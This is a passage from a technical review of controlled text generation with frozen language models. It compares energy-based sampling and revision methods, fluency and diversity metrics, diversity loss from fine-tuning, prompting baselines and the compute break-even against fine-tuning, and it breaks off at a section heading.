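Regenerating the ending is wasteful when one word in the first sentence is at fault. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, edit single tokens instead, using BERT, a model trained to fill in gaps from the words on both sides. The program hides a random token, draws a replacement from BERT's probabilities, and accepts it with probability

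```
min( 1,  exp(E(y) − E(y′)) · b(old token) / b(new token) )
```

where b is BERT's probability for the token in that gap. There is no left-to-right base model here, so the energy itself has to cover fluency. It is a weighted sum of BERT's own score for the sentence, an attribute classifier's energy and, when the program is revising a given text, the number of words changed.

In a test of switching restaurant reviews between negative and positive, the program changed only 1.8 to 2.8 words per sentence. According to a classifier not used in the editing, 83% to 90% of the results had the requested sentiment, compared with about 80% for two systems trained for the task.

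Writing new text from a short prompt was harder. The classifier in the energy function detected the requested sentiment in 96% of 20-token texts, but the separate classifier detected it in only 66%. This gap suggests many edits raised the first classifier's score without changing the sentiment much. Raters preferred the fluency of these texts to PPLM's in 71% of comparisons at 12 tokens, 63% at 20 and 47% at 50, so the advantage disappeared as texts grew longer.

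The program goes over every position 8 to 15 times, or 160 to 300 proposals for a 20-token text. Computing BERT's fluency score involves masking each position in turn, so each proposal requires scoring 20 masked copies. Generation took 8 seconds per text, compared with 0.4 seconds for FUDGE. The output length must also be fixed in advance.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

Single-token edits are slow partly because they take many steps, but more fundamentally because getting from one good text to another can mean passing through a bad one. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of turning "How are you?" into the Shakespearean "How art thou?", which requires passing through the ungrammatical "How art you?". If that sentence has an energy 5 units above the original, the program accepts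 it less than 1% of the time, even when BERT proposes it. The program therefore takes a very long time to move between such good texts, which statisticians call slow mixing.

To fix this, they have Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-trained language model, rewrite the whole sentence in the wanted style at every step. The energy combines a style classifier with a measure of how closely the rewrite matches the original's meaning. They run ten chains and return the result with the lowest energy.

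An exact acceptance rule needs the probability that the model would turn the new sentence back into the old one. Flan-T5 often repeated its input unchanged, which made the chain slow, so Forristal and colleagues replaced that probability with the probability of repeating the old sentence. If the model repeats a sentence half the time but would reverse the change only once in a thousand tries, the replacement makes A 500 times as large. The chain then accepts rewrites far more easily, but it is no longer guaranteed to reach the tilted distribution.

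The scores below, from 0 to 1, combine style accuracy, similarity to a human rewrite and fluency. "Sample and rerank" means generating independent rewrites with Flan-T5 and keeping the one with the lowest energy.

| Task | One token at a time | Whole sentence | Sample and rerank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern to Shakespearean | 0.051 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Shakespearean to modern | 0.151 | 0.320 | 0.329 |
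| Informal to formal | 0.032 | 0.504 | 0.408 |
| Formal to informal | 0.266 | 0.382 | 0.385 |

The two formality tasks are the fairest comparison of revision and reranking, because both methods generated 100 rewrites per sentence. Revision was clearly better at making text formal but no better at making it informal. On the Shakespeare tasks, revision used 200 rewrites and reranking only 10, yet reranking did equally well in one direction. Revision seems to help most when one rewrite rarely changes the style enough and a second can build on it.

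### Following the gradient

All of these methods depend on a good change appearing among the proposals. A gradient instead shows how to alter the numbers that represent a text so that its energy falls fastest. Tokens are discrete, so "aware" cannot change gradually into "sorry". Gradient methods therefore relax the text, replacing each token with a vector of continuous numbers.

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, compare their own method with two earlier ones of this kind. COLD stores a score for every vocabulary entry at each position. MuCoLa stores an embedding, the vector with which the base model represents a token. Both use Langevin dynamics, which repeats the update

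```
z ← z − η · ∇E(z) + √(2η) · ε
```

Here z stands for all the vectors, ∇E for the gradient of the energy, η for the step size and ε for fresh random noise. Without the noise, the vectors would move to the nearest minimum. The energy must include a fluency term.

At the end, the program has to turn the vectors back into tokens, and this step can produce incoherent text. Suppose "thank you" and "sorry about" are equally good. The first vector can settle halfway between "thank" and "sorry", and the second halfway between "you" and "about". Rounding each one separately may give "thank about". One of MuCoLa's positive sentences in the comparison begins "The chicken, is a perfect, and very, very, very".

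BOLT keeps the base model's left-to-right generation and learns a bias b_t to add to its token scores at each position t:

```
scores at position t = base model's scores + (1 − t/L) · b_t
```

where L is the output length. The program generates a complete text by taking the highest-scoring token each time, computes the energy, adjusts the biases by gradient descent and generates again. Picking the top token has no useful gradient, so the program calculates the gradient as if it had passed on the continuous probabilities instead. Because the model chooses each token after the actual tokens before it, the text stays coherent and far fewer rounds are enough. The limit was 8 rounds for sentiment, compared with 400 for COLD.

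The table shows the sentiment results, with GPT-2 Large as BOLT's base model. The second to fourth columns show the percentage of texts that the classifier in the energy, a separate classifier and human annotators, respectively, judged to have the requested sentiment. The last column shows how often annotators judged a method's text the most fluent of three.

| Method | Own classifier | Separate classifier | Annotators | Perplexity | Tokens per second | Most fluent |
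|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 61.5% | 55.1% | | 9.1 | 2.0 | |
| MuCoLa | 93.2% | 86.6% | 65.0% | 11.4 | 0.8 | 10.0% |
| Mix and Match | 96.1% | 85.0% | 33.9% | 66.8 | 1.6 | 15.6% |
| BOLT | 95.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 8.1 | 13.8 | 74.4% |

BOLT is by far the fastest and most fluent of the four methods, but MuCoLa controls sentiment better according to both the separate classifier and the annotators. The drop in sentiment-control scores from the classifiers to the annotators is more worrying than any difference between methods. Part of the drop occurs because annotators could answer "neutral", and they judged only 90 sentences. But Mix and Match's score falls from 96% to 34%, and scoring with a second classifier did not reveal most of the problem.

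BOLT also loses fluency when it needs many rounds. In a test that required an average of 4.5 given keywords in one sentence, Liu and colleagues allowed 100 rounds, and BOLT's perplexity rose to 34.6, compared with 18.6 for COLD. In a toxicity test, BOLT cut the share of toxic outputs from 30.7% to 11.1% but nearly doubled perplexity, from 6.6 to 12.8. It also stops at a low energy instead of sampling from the tilted distribution, so it has no β to set the balance between low energy and fluency.

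### Sampling ahead instead of revising

The energy of complete texts can also guide generation from left to right, if the program writes out some possible endings before it commits to a block. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, do this without training any scorer of unfinished text. At each of a few points, the program

1. draws M candidates for the next block from the base model,
2. completes each candidate K times and averages exp(βr) over the K completions, and
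3. picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its average.

The average in step 2 estimates V, the quantity in the exact next-token rule. To limit computation, Li and colleagues recommend only 4 or 8 decision points and K = 3. In their experiments, drawing more candidates helped more than drawing more completions.

The reward is 1 if a completion's answer matches the majority of the sampled answers and 0 otherwise, so it is not learned. For attribute control, a builder would replace it with a classifier. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of maths, science and code, and time relative to ordinary generation. GRPO is a form of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

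| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Time | Qwen3-8B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 44.0% | 1× | 60.6% | 1× |
| Best-of-N | 51.7% | 3.5× | 66.3% | 5.2× |
| ETS | 54.8% | 7.2× | 69.3% | 7.4× |
| ETS with a small model for the completions | | | 66.5% | 5.3× |
| GRPO | 48.1% | 1× | 66.0% | 1× |

ETS is three points better than best-of-N on both models but takes longer. The faster version of ETS takes about as long as best-of-N and is almost exactly as accurate. Li and colleagues compared methods over a range of time budgets only on code, where they found that ETS did better than the other methods when running times were similar.

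The faster version uses a smaller model to write the completions. To correct for the difference between the models, it weights each completion by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the smaller one. This correction is right on average but can be very noisy for long texts. If the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, independently, the total over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 2, and one of three completions will often have most of the total weight.

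### Access to the models

The methods differ in how much access they need to the base model and the scorer. Methods that need gradients cannot use a model available only as a paid service.

| Method | What changes in each step | Needed from the language model | Needed from the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-Based Decoding, QAlign | Everything after a random cut | Continuations of a given opening | A score for complete texts |
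| Mix and Match | One token | A gap-filling model's probabilities | A score for complete texts |
| Forristal and colleagues | The whole sentence | Rewrites and their probabilities | A score for complete texts |
| COLD, MuCoLa, BOLT | Vectors for every position | Gradients | Gradients and the same vocabulary |
| ETS | The next block | Continuations, plus probabilities if a small model helps | A score for complete texts |

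To make their RoBERTa classifier share GPT-2's vocabulary, Liu and colleagues had to give it GPT-2's tokenizer and embeddings and then retrain it. Gradient-based methods also can't use a scorer that counts, for example, the required keywords in a text, unless the builder finds a smooth substitute for the count.

### When to stop revising

A program that stops too early returns something close to its first draft. If each step picks one of 12 cut positions at random, and only one of them is the very start, there is a 35% chance that 12 steps pass without a proposal to change the opening. A rude first sentence may then survive even though the scorer penalises it heavily. Starting several runs from different drafts reduces this risk. It also makes the problem visible, because runs whose average energies still differ clearly after the last step have not had time to settle.

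Stopping as soon as the text meets a requirement can leave it disfluent. In one BOLT comparison, all the methods stopped once a single keyword appeared. Every text therefore met the requirement, but MuCoLa's perplexity was 125, and one of COLD's texts contained "the stars are router server router". A stopping rule for relaxed text should check fluency as well as the attribute. An attribute threshold alone is safer for BOLT and for methods that regenerate the ending, because the base model writes each draft from left to right.

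The builder must also decide which draft to return. The last draft of a long run is a sample from the tilted distribution, but it may be worse than an earlier draft. Returning the lowest-energy draft of the run avoids this, but it makes the procedure a form of best-of-N, with the same risk of overoptimisation.

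## Fluency and diversity compared with fine-tuning

Controlled replies can have the requested attribute and still read badly or be nearly identical to one another. Comparing a steered frozen model with a fine-tuned one therefore requires measuring fluency and diversity as well as the attribute, though every common measure can give bad text a good score.

### What each measure misses

Attribute success is the share of outputs that a classifier puts in the requested class, whether or not the text makes sense. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) gives examples from diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text over repeated passes. Uniform steering of two models' internal activations produced text that scored as positive, formal and about sport but was garbled, with a perplexity above 250.

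A text that needs several attributes should count as a success only if it has all of them. Lorandi and Belz (2026) re-ran 12 control systems under the same conditions in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. One system got the sentiment right in 85.5% of its texts and the topic right in 64.9%, an average of 75.2%, but it got both right in only 53.9%.

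Perplexity, the usual proxy for fluency, measures how hard a text is for an outside language model to predict. Below a certain point, lower perplexity does not mean more fluent text. In the style-control tests in *LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2024), human-written text had a perplexity of 35.4, while uncontrolled text from a small model had 12.7. Human raters scored the fluency of four systems, and the one with the lowest perplexity (12.0) got the lowest rating, 3.73 out of 5.

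A few odd texts can also make an average perplexity misleading. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has 150,000, the mean is about 1,520, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 22. Lorandi and Belz report a mean of 47 for Llama 2 with a plain instruction and 1,481 for the same model with two examples added to the prompt. They suggest that the outside model may be biased against less common wording, and prefer a score called SLOR, which corrects for how rare each token is. A few extreme texts could also explain the jump, and the median would help show whether they do.

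The simplest measure of diversity is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. "Thank you for your patience" and "thank you for your order" contain eight word pairs, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 62.5%. Distinct-n falls as the collection of outputs grows, because common phrases recur. Random words score close to 100%. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between each output and the others, so a lower value means more diversity.

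Both of these measure only wording, so a system can score well by expressing one idea in 16 different ways. To measure diversity of meaning, a program converts each output into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and averages the distances between pairs. This method can miss differences in style, since the embeddings of a polite and a curt version of the same answer may be very close together.

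MAUVE groups texts by their embeddings and compares how often human and generated texts fall into each group. The human texts must also have the requested attribute. Otherwise, a system that is always polite scores lower because its replies differ from an ordinary mixture. Lorandi and Belz cite earlier work in which MAUVE was insensitive to some errors, such as cut-off text.

Human preference is the best evidence of quality, but a rater who compares one output from each system cannot tell whether either system writes the same reply every time.

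KL divergence from the base model includes every change, useful or not. If 5% of the base model's replies are polite, making every reply polite requires a divergence of at least ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Ending every reply with a sign-off that the base model uses once in a thousand replies requires at least 6.9 nats. A fine-tuned model that learns to add such a sign-off therefore has a large divergence without being any more polite or less fluent.

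### Diversity for one prompt and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separate two quantities that a single diversity score can confuse. For any diversity measure D,

```
per-prompt diversity   = average over prompts of D(K outputs to that prompt)
cross-prompt diversity = D(one output from each prompt)
```

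A support system that always gives the same good answer to the same question has no per-prompt diversity, but its customers may never notice. Anyone who writes to it twice will notice if every answer opens with "Thank you so much for reaching out!", which lowers cross-prompt diversity. Per-prompt diversity matters more for brainstorming or fiction, where users ask for several versions of the same thing.

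### When the scorer is also the judge

A method that lowers an energy usually scores well on the classifier that supplies the energy. BOLT's success rate on sentiment was 95.8% with its own classifier but 80.1% with a separate one. Lorandi and Belz re-ran BOLT on the same prompts and got 64.9%, averaged over three classifiers.

Fine-tuning has the same problem if its reward comes from the classifier that is later used to evaluate it. An independent classifier also makes errors. Lorandi and Belz used three classifiers to score the same texts from GeDi, a token-steering system, and got 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%. The lowest score came from a classifier that had found only 73% of the positive reviews in a benchmark. Comparing several classifiers trained on different data reveals such a fault, and a few hundred human labels can then be used to determine which classifier is right.

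### Twelve systems under the same conditions

The re-run used 7,231 prompts from four datasets, with three random seeds and each system's original settings. For sentiment, each system had to write one positive and one negative text per prompt. The table shows success averaged across the three classifiers.

| System | Type | Success | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Fine-tuning | 92.6% | 75 | 38.8% |
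| DisCup | Trained prefix for a frozen model | 91.5% | 118 | 52.8% |
| GeDi | Token steering | 91.2% | 99 | 62.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Plain instruction | 90.7% | 47 | 32.3% |
| Falcon 40B | Plain instruction | 79.8% | 1,911 | 33.2% |
| PPLM | Token steering | 73.8% | 30 | 32.7% |
| BOLT | Draft revision | 63.6% | 17 | 43.0% |
| CAT-PAW | Token steering | 61.1% | 129 | 33.8% |
| DExperts | Token steering | 50.4% | 65 | 56.1% |

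The top four are within two points of one another and include a fine-tuned model, a steered one and a prompted one. Diversity and perplexity vary more. GeDi's distinct-2 and perplexity were both about twice Llama 2's.

DExperts scored 50.4%, about what a system would get by ignoring the request. Deng and Raffel list DExperts at 94.5% for turning neutral prompts positive, so the re-run probably failed to apply the steering. Multi CTG, a fine-tuned system, also scored almost exactly what guessing would give, with 50.1% on two sentiments, 24.9% on four topics and 12.5% on both together. These two results are therefore weak evidence about the methods.

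On topic control, Prior CTG (84.3%) and GeDi (84.0%) scored far higher than Llama 2 (55.6%). PPLM scored 72.1%, but only on science, its one available topic and the easiest of the four. On keywords, the fine-tuned model C BART included all four requested words in every text, while BOLT and the two prompted models did so in 27% to 29% of texts. BOLT's distinct-2 of 82.8% was by far the highest in that test, at least partly because BOLT was so slow that it ran on only 35 of the prompts, and a smaller collection of texts automatically raises distinct-n.

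Lorandi and Belz's conclusion that specialised systems consistently beat general-purpose models holds for topics and keywords but barely for sentiment, where a plain instruction came within two points of the best system and produced text with lower perplexity. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so current models probably follow such instructions better.

The re-run also shows why a builder should not compare systems using published figures. Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their own results, covering six systems, with the originals. Five were lower and three were higher, and the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.31.

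### Forty numerical targets at once

Sentiment is easy to steer because many different texts count as positive. Elgaar and Amiri tested a harder task, generating text that matches target values for up to 40 properties, such as word count, number of clauses and the age at which people usually learn the words. Their system, LingGen, is a 350-million-parameter model trained on 6.8 million texts. A small network converts the targets into a vector and adds it to the embedding of the token that starts the text. During training, Elgaar and Amiri hid a random share of the targets so that the model would learn to work with any subset.

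Most of the competing methods used the same base model. The steering methods used a learned scorer that predicts the 40 properties. The table shows the average squared error, with each property scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Four methods, including three in the table, were too slow to test with fewer than 40 targets.

| Method | Type | 1 target | 40 targets | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
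| No control | | 1.96 | 2.03 | 12.7 |
| LingGen | Fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.90 | 15.4 |
| PTG | Fine-tuning | 2.11 | 0.60 | 21.5 |
| MCTune | Fine-tuning | 2.89 | 9.90 | 16.4 |
| BOLT | Draft revision | 1.24 | 2.59 | 12.0 |
| Guided decoding | Token steering | 5.56 | 3.24 | 20.5 |
| Mix and Match | Draft revision | | 1.58 | 165.0 |
| COLD | Draft revision | | 3.99 | 11.3 |
| PPLM | Token steering | | 5.99 | 10.7 |
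| Llama 3.1-70B | Prompting | 4.22 | 3.11 | 14.5 |

On this scale, two unrelated texts differ by about 2, which is what the uncontrolled model scores. A text with an average value for every property would score about 1. With 40 targets, most of the steering methods did worse than no control. Mix and Match reduced the error, but its perplexity of 165 suggests that this made its text less readable. With one target, BOLT was almost as accurate as LingGen.

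LingGen has the lowest error averaged over all the settings, but PTG, another fine-tuned model, has a lower error at 40. LingGen's errors also vary widely between properties. It missed the target word count by only 1.8 words on average, compared with 14.1 for the uncontrolled model, so an overall error near 1 must come from other properties that it barely controls. MCTune is also fine-tuned but has an error of 9.90, so fine-tuning does not guarantee good control either.

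Human raters gave the trained models LingGen and PTG 4.60 and 4.20 out of 5 for fluency. The two steering methods they rated, BOLT and PiLM, got 3.73 and 3.80. The evidence favours training a model when the text must meet many precise targets. A steering method has to meet all 40 targets while it writes each text, using a scorer that only estimates how closely the text matches them.

### Comparing curves instead of points

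Most methods have a setting that trades fluency for control, so the choice of setting can determine which method looks better. Deng and Raffel published results for enough settings of their token-steering method, RAD, to show this. RAD scores the k most probable tokens at each step. The task was to positively continue prompts that GPT-2 Large always continued negatively. The fine-tuning methods in the comparison were PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and Quark, which fine-tunes on text labelled with the attribute being controlled.

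| Method | Positive | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 43.1% | 15.2 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 46.6% | 14.5 | 0.80 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 10 | 20.0% | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 20 | 35.2% | 14.6 | 0.78 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 30 | 43.9% | 16.7 | 0.77 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 40 | 48.4% | 19.2 | 0.76 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 60 | 53.2% | 25.1 | 0.73 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 60 | 63.6% | 39.2 | 0.78 |

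At Quark's perplexity of 14.5, RAD succeeds 35.2% of the time and Quark 46.6%. Interpolating between β = 30 and β = 40 gives RAD a perplexity of 18.2 at Quark's success rate. Reporting only the last row, where RAD beats Quark by 17 points, would leave out this difference in fluency.

The gap is wider when the goal is negative text. For prompts that GPT-2 continued positively, Quark left 27.5% of continuations positive at a perplexity of 14.7. RAD left 57.2% positive at a perplexity of 15.4, and reached 28.8% only at a perplexity of 40.1. But PPO and Quark were both trained using the same classifier that scored the continuations, so some of their lead may come from learning its quirks.

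RAD nearly matches Quark on toxicity. Quark's outputs had an average maximum toxicity of 0.196 over 25 continuations, at a perplexity of 12.5, and RAD reaches the same toxicity at a perplexity of about 12.9. RAD could also lower toxicity to 0.148, with perplexity rising to 13.7. PPO and Quark were again trained using the evaluation tool, the Perspective API, and their scores came from an older version of it. DAPT, which further trains the model on non-toxic text, did worse than RAD on both measures, with a toxicity of 0.270 and a perplexity of 31.2.

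To draw such a curve, a builder

1. fixes the prompts, length limit, sampling settings and judges for all methods,
2. runs each method at five or more strengths, including zero,
3. plots attribute success against fluency, and against diversity in a second graph, and
4. compares the methods at equal fluency or equal success, interpolating between points where necessary.

Fine-tuned models need a curve too, which means training with several KL penalties or keeping checkpoints from different stages. Sampling settings also affect perplexity on their own. In the toxicity test at β = 30, increasing k from 20 to 50 left RAD's toxicity almost unchanged but raised its perplexity from 12.7 to 17.3.

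A curve also shows where stronger steering starts to harm the text. With the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, RAD lowered toxicity from 0.337 to 0.232 at a steering strength of β = 100, while perplexity rose only from 10.4 to 12.3. At β = 500, toxicity was 0.133, but perplexity had risen to 28.6 and distinct-2 had fallen from 0.80 to 0.70. At that strength, the score outweighs nearly all differences in the base model's word probabilities, so RAD often selects words that fit the sentence badly.

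### Results at equal KL divergence

Mudgal and colleagues compared methods at equal KL divergence from the base model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The fine-tuning methods were PPO; DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs without a reinforcement-learning step; and IPO, a variant of DPO with extra regularisation. The generation-time methods were token-by-token steering with Controlled Decoding, a blockwise best-of-N version of it, and ordinary best-of-N.

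One test used the length of the reply as the reward. A program can measure length exactly, so no method could exploit a faulty scorer. Token steering gave longer replies than DPO and IPO at the same divergence. Best-of-N did better than PPO. The blockwise version, which chose among 6 blocks at a time, matched best-of-50 in length and divergence.

When a larger model judged replies meant to be helpful and harmless, token steering did hardly better than fine-tuning. The blockwise version did much better than PPO and IPO but worse than best-of-N. This may be partly because the reward model, which scores complete texts, ranked 71% of test pairs correctly, while the prefix scorers ranked only 63% correctly. Best-of-N also did best on summaries, ahead of the blockwise version and IPO.

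The KL divergences for best-of-N and the blockwise method are upper bounds, so a comparison using the exact values may favour them slightly more. But equal divergence does not mean equal fluency or diversity. If some of a fine-tuned model's divergence comes from harmless habits, such as a fixed sign-off, comparing at equal divergence makes fine-tuning look worse than a reader would judge it to be.

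Fine-tuning and steering can also be combined. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection to a DPO-trained model, with each method contributing about 2.5 nats of divergence. Choosing among 8 blocks with this model gave about the same win rate and total divergence as choosing among 32 with the original model. Berdoz and colleagues also steered preference-trained models, including 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, but they measured reward and win rate, which do not capture diversity.

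### How much diversity fine-tuning removes

Kirk and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts from fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences gave much less varied answers to the same prompt than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Their answers to different prompts were also more alike on some measures, though this difference was smaller. However, the reinforcement-learned models did better on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data.

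In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of diversity at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the outputs' embeddings. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained.

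| Training route | After supervised training | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (direct answers) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | | | 93% |

The training data seem to matter at least as much as the algorithm. The Think model's supervised examples came from only two other models. The Instruct model started from that less diverse checkpoint, was trained on examples from a wider range of sources, and recovered about 40% of the lost diversity. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the original diversity, even though its training had no KL penalty to stop it from converging on a single text.

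Measures of wording did not show this loss of diversity. On story prompts, a length-corrected version of distinct-n rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think model's stories were therefore more varied in wording but more similar in content. A judge model preferred them to the base model's stories in over 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero's stories were as diverse as the base model's, but the judge preferred them only about half the time.

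Some of the lost diversity is harmless because it comes from removing wrong answers, which are more varied than right ones. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again on correct outputs only. Less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained on one set of coding problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

These models had broad training, and fine-tuning for one attribute may narrow a model less. The effect is still a reason to freeze the weights, because the training changed outputs on every kind of task, whereas an energy function affects only the requests that use it. A developer can get much of the same benefit from fine-tuning by keeping the trained part separate, as a prefix or another small add-on, and loading it only when needed.

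But the frozen model has often already been through this training. On average, 16 outputs from the final Olmo models contained only about 1.8 different meanings. This lack of variety limits any method that depends on a varied pool of outputs. For example, taking the most common of 16 answers to school maths problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, but the Think model's by only 0.4. Selecting for tone may still work, since replies with the same meaning can differ in politeness. A builder can check this by measuring how much the energy varies between outputs for the same prompt.

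The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes a related problem for researchers who use models to simulate groups of people. A model that has lost conceptual diversity cannot represent a population whose members think differently from one another, and selecting among its outputs will not restore the missing views.

### How much diversity selection removes

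Selection also makes the outputs less diverse, by an amount that depends on the strength. For the example of four replies to a complaint, the table gives the effective number of replies, which is the exponential of the distribution's entropy. It equals 4 if all four replies are equally likely and 1 if the system always gives the same one.

| System | Average energy | Effective number of replies |
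|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.275 | 3.1 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.498 | 3.8 |
| Tilt, β = 2 | −0.027 | 2.9 |
| Tilt, β = 5 | −0.397 | 1.7 |
| Best of 4 | 0.379 | 3.4 |
| Best of 16 | −0.252 | 2.2 |
| Best of 64 | −0.481 | 1.2 |

A mild tilt makes the replies more varied here because it moves probability from the most common reply to rarer ones. A strong tilt or a large pool leaves only a few likely replies. At β = 3, the tilt has almost the same average energy as best-of-16 and about the same effective number of replies, 2.3. Resampling at moderate β therefore preserves more diversity than best-of-N with a large N mainly because it selects less strongly.

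A real model has far more than four possible replies. If the energy is unrelated to an output's probability under the base model, selection lowers the entropy by exactly the KL divergence. Best-of-64 then divides the effective number of outputs by at most 24, which still leaves many. Fine-tuning has no such limit. The selected texts may still share features that the scorer rates highly, such as an apology in the first sentence, so a builder should measure diversity of meaning and diversity across prompts for the selected outputs too.

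### Text that the frozen model almost never writes

The strongest argument for fine-tuning is that it can produce outputs so rare under the base model that no candidate pool of practical size is likely to contain one. Supervised training on a few thousand demonstrations can make such text common because the examples come from outside the model. C BART's perfect score on keywords fits this explanation, though it also helps that C BART builds the sentence by inserting and replacing words around the required ones.

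Reinforcement learning is closer to the frozen model in this respect, because it learns from the model's own outputs. If an attribute never appears in those outputs at the start of training, it can't be rewarded, so developers often begin with supervised examples.

Token steering can produce texts that would rarely appear in a pool of complete outputs. In the sentiment test above, GPT-2's rate of positive continuations was 0.0%, so reranking would have had almost nothing to choose from, yet RAD raised the rate to 63.6%. This worked because each positive word was reasonably likely at its own step, even though a whole positive text was not. Steering fails when the necessary words are very unlikely, as with a specialist format or a dialect that the base model has barely learned.

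### Prompting as the baseline

Both approaches have to beat the simplest alternative, which is to ask an instruction-tuned model for the attribute. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested how precisely such prompting controls an attribute's strength. They asked three models to write arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data at five levels of an attribute, from none to maximum. GPT-4.1 then compared the outputs in pairs. The score is the rank correlation between the requested and judged orders, where 1 means they match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

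Each cell in the table gives two averages over the three kinds of text. The first is for prompts that specified one attribute, and the second is for prompts that also specified a fixed level of another. Humour was paired with persuasiveness, and politeness with clarity.

| Attribute | Llama 3.2-11B | Gemma 3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.77 → 0.39 | 0.95 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.87 |
| Politeness | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.97 → 0.83 | 0.94 → 0.87 |
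| Clarity | 0.21 → 0.01 | 0.53 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.59 |

Prompting gave two of the three models nearly perfect control over politeness or humour when only one attribute was controlled, which leaves an energy function little to add. Adding a second attribute weakened control, severely for Llama. Clarity was hard to control even on its own, perhaps because these models write clearly by default and the judge had few differences to rank. Labroo and colleagues tested only prompting, so their results show where another method might help, but not whether it would.

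Prompting did badly on precise numerical targets. In Elgaar and Amiri's test, Llama 3.1-70B had a higher error than the small uncontrolled model however many targets were set, even though its prompt defined each property and gave the target value. Adding examples to the prompt does not reliably help. In Lorandi and Belz's test, adding two examples lowered Llama 2's success rate on sentiment from 90.7% to 82.1%.

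Much of the research on steering omits a prompted instruction-tuned model as a baseline. The Energy-Based Decoding results, for instance, come from models without instruction training, so they do not show whether the method would improve on that baseline. A builder can test this by giving every system in the comparison the same instruction and running the frozen model with and without the energy function. If the frozen model's two curves overlap, the energy function adds no improvement over the instruction alone.

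## Cost compared with fine-tuning

An energy function adds computation to every output the frozen model generates, while fine-tuning takes extra computation only once. Which method uses less computation overall therefore depends mostly on how many outputs the system will produce.

### The break-even point

Let F be the cost of fine-tuning, S the cost of training the scorer, g the cost of generating one ordinary output, and e the extra cost of controlling it. After M outputs the totals are

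```
fine-tuned model            = F + M · g
frozen model with a scorer  = S + M · (g + e)

equal when  M = (F − S) / e
```

The frozen model is cheaper below this number of outputs and the fine-tuned model above it.

Here is an example with invented figures. Fine-tuning takes 500 more GPU-hours than training the scorer, and generating one output takes 0.001 GPU-hours (3.6 seconds on one GPU). Best-of-16 generates 15 extra drafts for each output, so e = 0.015 GPU-hours and the break-even point is 500/0.015, or about 33,000 outputs. A service that answers 1,000 messages a day would reach it in about a month. If scoring a draft takes 5% as long as generating it, the break-even point falls only slightly, to about 31,600.

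The next table varies the pool size and the length of the output, assuming that generation cost is proportional to length.

| Pool size | A quarter of the length | Original length | Four times the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 667,000 | 167,000 | 42,000 |
| 16 | 133,000 | 33,000 | 8,300 |
| 64 | 32,000 | 7,900 | 2,000 |

The table keeps the cost of fine-tuning fixed. But in reinforcement learning, the model generates text throughout training, so longer outputs also raise the cost of training. If the costs of training and generation grow by the same factor, output length doesn't change the break-even point.

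A system that returns the first draft to pass a threshold needs fewer drafts on average than one that always fills its pool. In the earlier example, with a 5% pass rate and a limit of 64, it needed an average of 19 drafts, which raises the break-even point from 7,900 outputs to about 27,000. If a better prompt raises the pass rate to 50%, the average falls to two drafts and the break-even point rises to 500,000 outputs.

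The type of fine-tuning can matter even more. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) reports training times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100,000 coding problems. One pass of supervised fine-tuning took half an hour on one H100 processor. One pass of reinforcement learning took about 28 hours on two, or 112 times as many GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning for an attribute usually needs a reward model as well, so S appears in both totals and only the training run counts towards the difference. Supervised fine-tuning on existing examples needs no scorer and may take less compute than training one, in which case it uses less in total from the first output.

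Each new attribute or base model requires another fine-tuning run, whose cost must be recovered over a new set of outputs. A company that sends 20,000 replies a month and changes its tone guidelines every month never reaches the 33,000 outputs needed to recover the cost of each run. The scorer may need retraining too, but its training cost, S, is usually much smaller than the cost of reinforcement learning on a large model.

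### Waiting time and memory

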